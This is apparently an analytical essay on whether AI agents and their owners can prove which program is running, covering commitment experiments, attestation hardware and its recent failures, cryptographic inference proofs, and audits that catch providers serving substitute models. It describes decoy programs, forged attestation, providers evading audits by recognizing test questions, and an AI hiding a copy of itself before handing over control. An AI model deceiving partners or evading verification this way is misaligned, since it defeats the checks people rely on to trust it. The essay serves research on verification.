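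In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the test three times, once without success. They then combined their results with those of the original study and two other replications. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were 2.19 times as high for a partner who cooperated as for one who defected. The analysis excludes players who announced that they would defect, whom everyone believed. Players predicted cooperation too often, and Sparks and colleagues describe the accuracy as "far from perfect".

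We can treat this ability as a natural check with a detection rate q and a false-alarm rate p. The conversion below is new. An odds ratio of 2.19 links the two rates but doesn't determine either, because a more suspicious person catches more defectors but also wrongly suspects more cooperators. The last column gives the detection rate that Block and Levine's condition requires with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0.

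| Cooperators wrongly suspected (p) | Defectors caught (q) | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 20% | 35% | 36% |
| 30% | 48% | 44% |

People this perceptive could deter deception by defecting whenever they felt suspicious, but only if they wrongly suspected at least 21% of cooperators. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they would have to wrongly suspect about half of them. The 21% estimate is rough because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.34 to 3.57, corresponds to a range of 10% to 73%. People tend to trust others, so their intuition alone is probably too weak to deter deception.

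How well people predict a partner's choice may also depend on whether they have talked about the game. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (2013), Manson, Gervais and Kline had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only then told them about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The students correctly guessed how a partner had treated them in 109 of 206 cases, compared with 108 expected by chance. In 87% of cases, they expected the partner to make the same choice as they had. Other students who watched the conversations on video did little better. Manson and colleagues point out that players who know about the game in advance can say what they plan to do, so predicting their choices becomes a matter of detecting lies.

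Some clues to a lie are visible in a person's face. Manson and colleagues cite an experiment by Reed and colleagues in which people who smiled while promising to cooperate were more likely to cooperate than people who showed contempt. A decoy copied from an honest program offers no such clue.

### Acting on a noisy signal

Bagwell's argument that slight noise can destroy the value of commitment depends on followers who ignore what they observe. Huck and Müller tested whether real followers do this. Leaders chose between a high and a normal output, and followers responded to a signal about that choice. The signal was right 100%, 99%, or 90% of the time, depending on the version. Participants played five rounds, each with a different partner, and another group played ten rounds with the 90% signal.

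| Signal accuracy | Rounds | Leaders choosing high output, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 75% | 70% |
| 99% | 5 | 65% | 95% |
| 90% | 5 | 35% | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 27% | 82% |

With the 90% signal, most leaders began with the normal output, as Bagwell's pure-strategy equilibrium predicts. But followers mostly took the signal at face value. In the noisy versions, they responded to a signal of high output with the normal amount in only 16 of 212 cases. With experience, leaders learned that commitment worked and used it more. The small decline with a perfect signal may reflect boredom, since the game held no surprises. The version Huck and Müller published in 2000 covers four levels of signal quality and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

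*Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand 2010) briefly compares this experiment with later ones. Commitment worked almost perfectly when each player had two options, but much less well with twenty. Leaders with many options also tend to produce less than the theory predicts when followers see their choice perfectly, so noise probably doesn't explain the difference.

The errors in Huck and Müller's signals came from numbered chips that participants drew from an urn, so leaders could not choose what followers saw. Followers did well to trust such signals, but an owner who can show any program could easily exploit the same habit.

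### From people to programs

The promise experiments are consistent with the theorem on undetectable deviations, which assumes that payoffs depend only on actions. The payoffs in an experiment are sums of money, but someone who hates breaking a promise values defecting after making one at less than the money it brings, so that person is playing a different game. The aversion to lying lowers the payoff from deception, just as the resources needed to build a decoy do, so the promise is no longer cheap talk.

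A program has no aversion to breaking a promise unless its designer or its training gave it one. A designer might add a rule against departing from the disclosed code, and training might make a language model reluctant to deceive. If the rule or reluctance is reliable, the agent is in effect a bound agent, and such agents can benefit from cooperating if they make up at least a fifth of those that show the cooperative text. In Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, about four in five of the people who made promises kept them, well above that threshold.

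People can't switch off their conscience before a game, but a developer can remove a program's honesty by deleting a rule or retraining the model. If nobody else can see the change, honest agents become rarer for the same reason that bound agents do when others can't see that they are bound. High rates of promise keeping among students are therefore weak evidence of how programs will behave, even programs that were honest when first released.

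A person deciding what to disclose may still be honest out of conscience, but the temptation to lie would be greater than in the laboratory, where managers gave up $4 to keep a promise to one investor. The owner of a decoy can profit from one lie in thousands of games. Responsibility for a program can also pass to someone else. An engineer who takes over a system whose code a predecessor published is in much the same position as Vanberg's deciders with new partners, who were about as likely to roll whether or not someone else had promised the new partner a roll.

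## Real systems for showing which code is running

A reader who can verify which program is running does not have to rely on its owner's honesty. Several kinds of system can show that the disclosed program is the one running, but each still requires the reader to trust somebody, such as a host, a chip manufacturer or whoever guards the machine.

### A neutral host

The most direct method is a neutral host like Tennenholtz's shared computer, which rules out decoys because the players don't run anything themselves.

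Column must still trust the host. A host that secretly sides with Row could run a different program for Row, and Column would not notice until the payoffs arrived. The host must also control whatever the actions affect. And it sees both programs, which may contain trade secrets.

AI systems without a trusted host might build one together. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä's survey of how advanced AI systems could make credible commitments, considers an arbitrator that several systems of similar ability construct jointly so that none of them can secretly bias it. The arbitrator would examine agents and report whether they were likely to keep their commitments, but it would not punish anyone.

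This is much harder than running submitted programs, because the arbitrator has to understand the agents. Leskelä points out that researchers still can't explain most of the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they know how its neurons connect. The arbitrator would probably need far more computing power than the agents it examined, and would need more as they improved. Running it might cost more than the agreements were worth.

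### Building a new agent together

Two AIs could also avoid having to show each other what code they are running by handing over to a new agent. Dai (2008) proposed this in *trade or merge?*, a mailing list post. The AIs agree on a design for a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals. They build it together, each checking the construction, and then transfer all their information and assets to it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

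In a later online discussion, a critic asked Dai for a version simple enough to program. Dai described a construction service that receives a text from each player and builds one machine for each distinct text. Each player can then give its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves. Players who keep their resources move for themselves.

Suppose Row and Column send the same text, and the machine cooperates for both players if both have transferred their resources and otherwise defects. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, each gets 5 if both transfer. If Row keeps its resources, the machine defects on Column's behalf and Row gets at most 1. After Row transfers its resources, its old code no longer matters because Row has nothing left to act with.

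The critic accepted this as a model, but the construction service in it is a trusted host. Another participant asked how either AI could tell that the other had irrevocably given up control, and noted that one of them has to transfer control first. Dai replied that the AIs could make an early transfer safe by designing the machine so that, until the second transfer arrived, it would act just as the first AI would have acted alone. But Dai agreed that the proposal assumes the necessary technology exists. The proposal also doesn't help the AIs agree on a design, because Dai meant it to replace courts, not bargaining.

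Watching the construction shows each AI what the new agent is, but not whether the other AI has handed over everything. An AI could hide money or a copy of itself before construction starts. Leskelä raises a similar problem with agents that rebuild themselves to be readable, because they may have changed something in their surroundings first.

### Publicly executed contracts

A smart contract can take the host's place when the game consists entirely of transfers on a blockchain. Many computers in a network run the contract's code, and anyone can rerun it to check the result.

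Suppose each player owns a token that is worth 1 to its owner and 5 to the other player. If both players send their tokens to a contract, the contract can swap or return them, depending on the programs the players submitted. The code that everyone reads is also the code that moves the tokens, so neither player can show a decoy, and they don't need the collateral that contracts require when the game takes place elsewhere.

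The players have to trust that dishonest operators don't control the network, and they should check that nobody can replace the contract's code. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a single honest operator among several running the same work can expose a wrong result, but every additional operator that holds a secret is another place from which it can leak. Public contracts are therefore best for short programs that their owners don't mind revealing. Running a large AI model on every computer in a network would be very expensive, so the model usually has to run elsewhere and provide the contract with evidence of what it did.

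### Remote attestation

Special hardware can supply such evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. Phones use such areas to protect fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes. They can also report what they are running, in four steps:

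1. The owner loads a program into the protected area.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, a short number that changes if the code changes.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The reader checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the disclosed program.

If Row discloses the identical-code program but loads one that always defects, the hashes differ and Column can refuse to cooperate. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the system started with the approved software on genuine hardware. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware's design, an up-to-date list of approved hashes, and the manufacturer.

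A hash is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what code it stands for. For owners who want to keep their code private, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests having an auditor inspect the code once and publish the findings together with the hash. Readers can then confirm that the audited program is the one running, although they have to trust the auditor's account of what it does.

The reader also needs to know who physically controls the machine, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't cover. *Physical integrity* compares three large cloud companies on this point. Google's standard confidential machines came with no signed statement that they were in a Google data center. Microsoft's did, but the hardware report underneath described Microsoft's own software rather than the customer's. Amazon's system relies on Amazon for everything. Customers of all three must therefore trust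 the operator. Intel has published a format in which operators can sign for the processors they control, but the tools for it had not yet appeared.

### Failures of attestation in 2025 and 2026

According to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, cloud services, blockchains, AI, finance and defense contractors depend on this hardware. In September and October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestation reports that pass the standard checks. SecurityWeek reported that the October attack worked on the latest Intel and AMD systems and also broke the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on those systems.

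In its 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail*, Intel repeats that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD takes the same position. Intel plans to replace SGX, its older design, with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but the October attack also worked on TDX.

A different weakness became public in July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) described the finding by researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. A user could verify a genuine server and still send data to another machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP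 Confidential Computing* (2026) covered another attack by someone in control of the server.

These failures mean that attestation has no single detection rate q. If Row rents a machine in a well-guarded data center and can't get at the hardware, the check should catch nearly every decoy. If Row owns the machine and can forge reports that look genuine, the check flags decoys no more often than honest programs, so it can't support cooperation.

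Owners who can't forge reports are in effect bound agents, and those who can are free. Accepting valid reports can still be worthwhile if enough of them come from bound agents, but forgers earn more, so owners have a reason to move to hardware they control. Readers could respond by accepting only reports from machines held by a third party. That third party would be a neutral host that only has to guard the machine and doesn't need to read the programs.

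### Cryptographic proofs of what a model computed

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, without any special hardware. The owner publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. After each run, the owner computes a proof that the committed weights turn the input into the output. The reader then checks the proof. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the reader compares the commitment with the announced identity of the model and then checks a separate proof for each layer. The reader has to trust the mathematics and the link between the commitment and the model's name, but not the owner or the machine.

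These proofs are still slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, and the reader can check the proof in 12 milliseconds, although the proof grows from 183 kilobytes to about 3.4 megabytes. It is faster because it reveals only the values along a path through the network. It is therefore a spot check, and how often it detects a substitute model depends on how much that model differs along such paths.

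*NanoZK* proves the layers independently, which can also shorten the wait. A model with 12 layers could use 14 machines at once, and the wait would be the time for one ordinary run plus the slowest proof. In tests on fairly small networks, the proofs were about 7 kilobytes per layer.

Other proofs cover how a model was trained. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long these proofs would take for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The estimates are sums of timings for individual operations on artificial data, and the same operations ran up to 70 times slower when other users were busy on the machine. For comparison, the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters.

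In a program game, a proof of output may add little if Row's disclosed program is public and never randomizes, because Column can run it and see that it outputs "cooperate". A proof is useful when Row's weights are secret or when running the program takes more computing power than Column has. In either case, Column learns the program's output but not whether Row will act on it.

### Audits of AI providers

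Companies that sell access to language models can save money by using decoys. A customer pays for a named model but sees only the text that comes back, so the company can run a cheaper one. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, describe the names of hosted models as "claims rather than cryptographic attestations". Attestation is rare in this market, so auditors mostly have to judge from the text which model is running.

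In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected responses to the same prompts from a provider and from a trusted copy of the model. They counted how often two responses had the same word or word fragment in the same position, and tested whether responses from different sources matched less often than responses from the same source. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (each a provider's version of a particular model) at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. A provider may have compressed the weights to save memory, added a watermark or made a programming error, so a difference does not prove deception. But some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

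In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services used across 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three popular ones. They identified the model behind each endpoint by comparing its answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Eleven endpoints did not match the advertised model. Two of the three endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

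Passing this test did not guarantee honest service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash passed, yet they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to the other 14, and it is not evidence about official providers.

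Honest providers also use different settings, which can look like substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by first adjusting for any shift that affects all the responses, then counting the individual responses that still look unlikely to come from the advertised model. It measured false alarms on 26 endpoints classed as honest, and it simulated providers that send 10% of requests to another model. The version of Gao and colleagues' test that it used for comparison never detected substitution at this rate with 200 requests, after the same allowance for honest variation.

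The table treats each audit as a check with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The last column, a new calculation, gives the detection rate needed to deter a decoy in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0.

| Audit | What it had to detect | False alarms | Detected | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Compressed or watermarked model | 5% | 77% (median) | 24% |
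| Zhang and colleagues, fixed questions | Different model | 3% | 95% | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, using Gao's test | Different model | 5% | 81% | 24% |
| *API-TAIL*, all substitutes | Different model for 10% of requests | Up to 7% | 99% (median) | 26% |
| *API-TAIL*, hardest substitute | Previous release for 10% of requests | Up to 0.2% | 0% | 20% |

The first four audits do far better than they need to, but deterrence depends on the substitute that is hardest to catch, since a provider that knew the detection rates would choose it. In the last row, the substitute is the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and tested with requests like those of ordinary users. The audit caught it only 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

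Other tests have similar limits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of a compressed version, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could make it give a false name. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word are better evidence, but many providers don't disclose them.

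A provider may also recognize the audit. If auditors use a fixed public set of questions, the provider can send those questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. Wu and colleagues note that keeping the questions secret only delays this, because the provider sees each one when it arrives.

These audits also test for frequent substitution, since a provider saves little by substituting rarely. But a player in a one-shot game may need to deceive only once. If a provider substitutes another model in one request out of 10,000, an audit of 200 requests has only a 2% chance of receiving a substituted response.

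### What a verified program does not control

Even if Row's attestation is genuine, and Row's program reads Column's and outputs "cooperate", Row can still ignore the output or run a second program that defects. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, places external tools and services outside the protected boundary, even when the agent runs inside it. An agent that orders a payment through such a service can prove that it gave the order, but not that the service carried it out.

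Row can narrow this gap by giving the verified program sole control of a resource. For example, the program could create a secret key inside the protected area, and a bank account could accept only orders signed with that key. Row could then no longer use that account to defect. But Row might have another account, another server or an employee, and a proof about one program can't show that Row isn't running another.

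Attestation is better suited to trades than to promises of restraint. If Row cooperates by handing something over, Column can require the verified program to hold it in advance. But if Row cooperates by refraining from something, such as attacking Column or copying its data, any other program that Row controls can defect.

The theorem on undetectable deviations also covers this case. We can treat everything Row operates as a single program and assume Column sees only the attested part. If the hidden part can change Row's action without changing what Column sees, Row has an undetectable deviation, however strong the proof about the visible part. Better verification may also break agreements that players already have because, as Duclaux and colleagues point out, it changes the information programs receive and so may change how they behave.

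Leskelä judges commitment mechanisms by whether they can express many kinds of agreement, work for many AI designs, and cost less than the agreements are worth. No mechanism in the survey clearly meets all three conditions. Simple automatic devices are easy to understand, but they can't express complicated agreements, and the agent that installs one may have arranged a way around it. An agent could send a delegate with different goals, but it would have to prove what the delegate's goals were. A good reputation is weak evidence when the stakes are rising, because an agent that plans to defect once the stakes are high enough has reason to be honest until then.

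Leskelä is more hopeful about combining methods. If A can verify B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their history, A and C may be able to make agreements through B. Combining methods helps less when the main obstacle is cost.

Leskelä also expects verification to favor cooperation over extortion, because verifying usually takes work from both sides. Column has good reason to examine proof that Row will cooperate, but may do better by refusing to look at proof that Row will carry out a threat.
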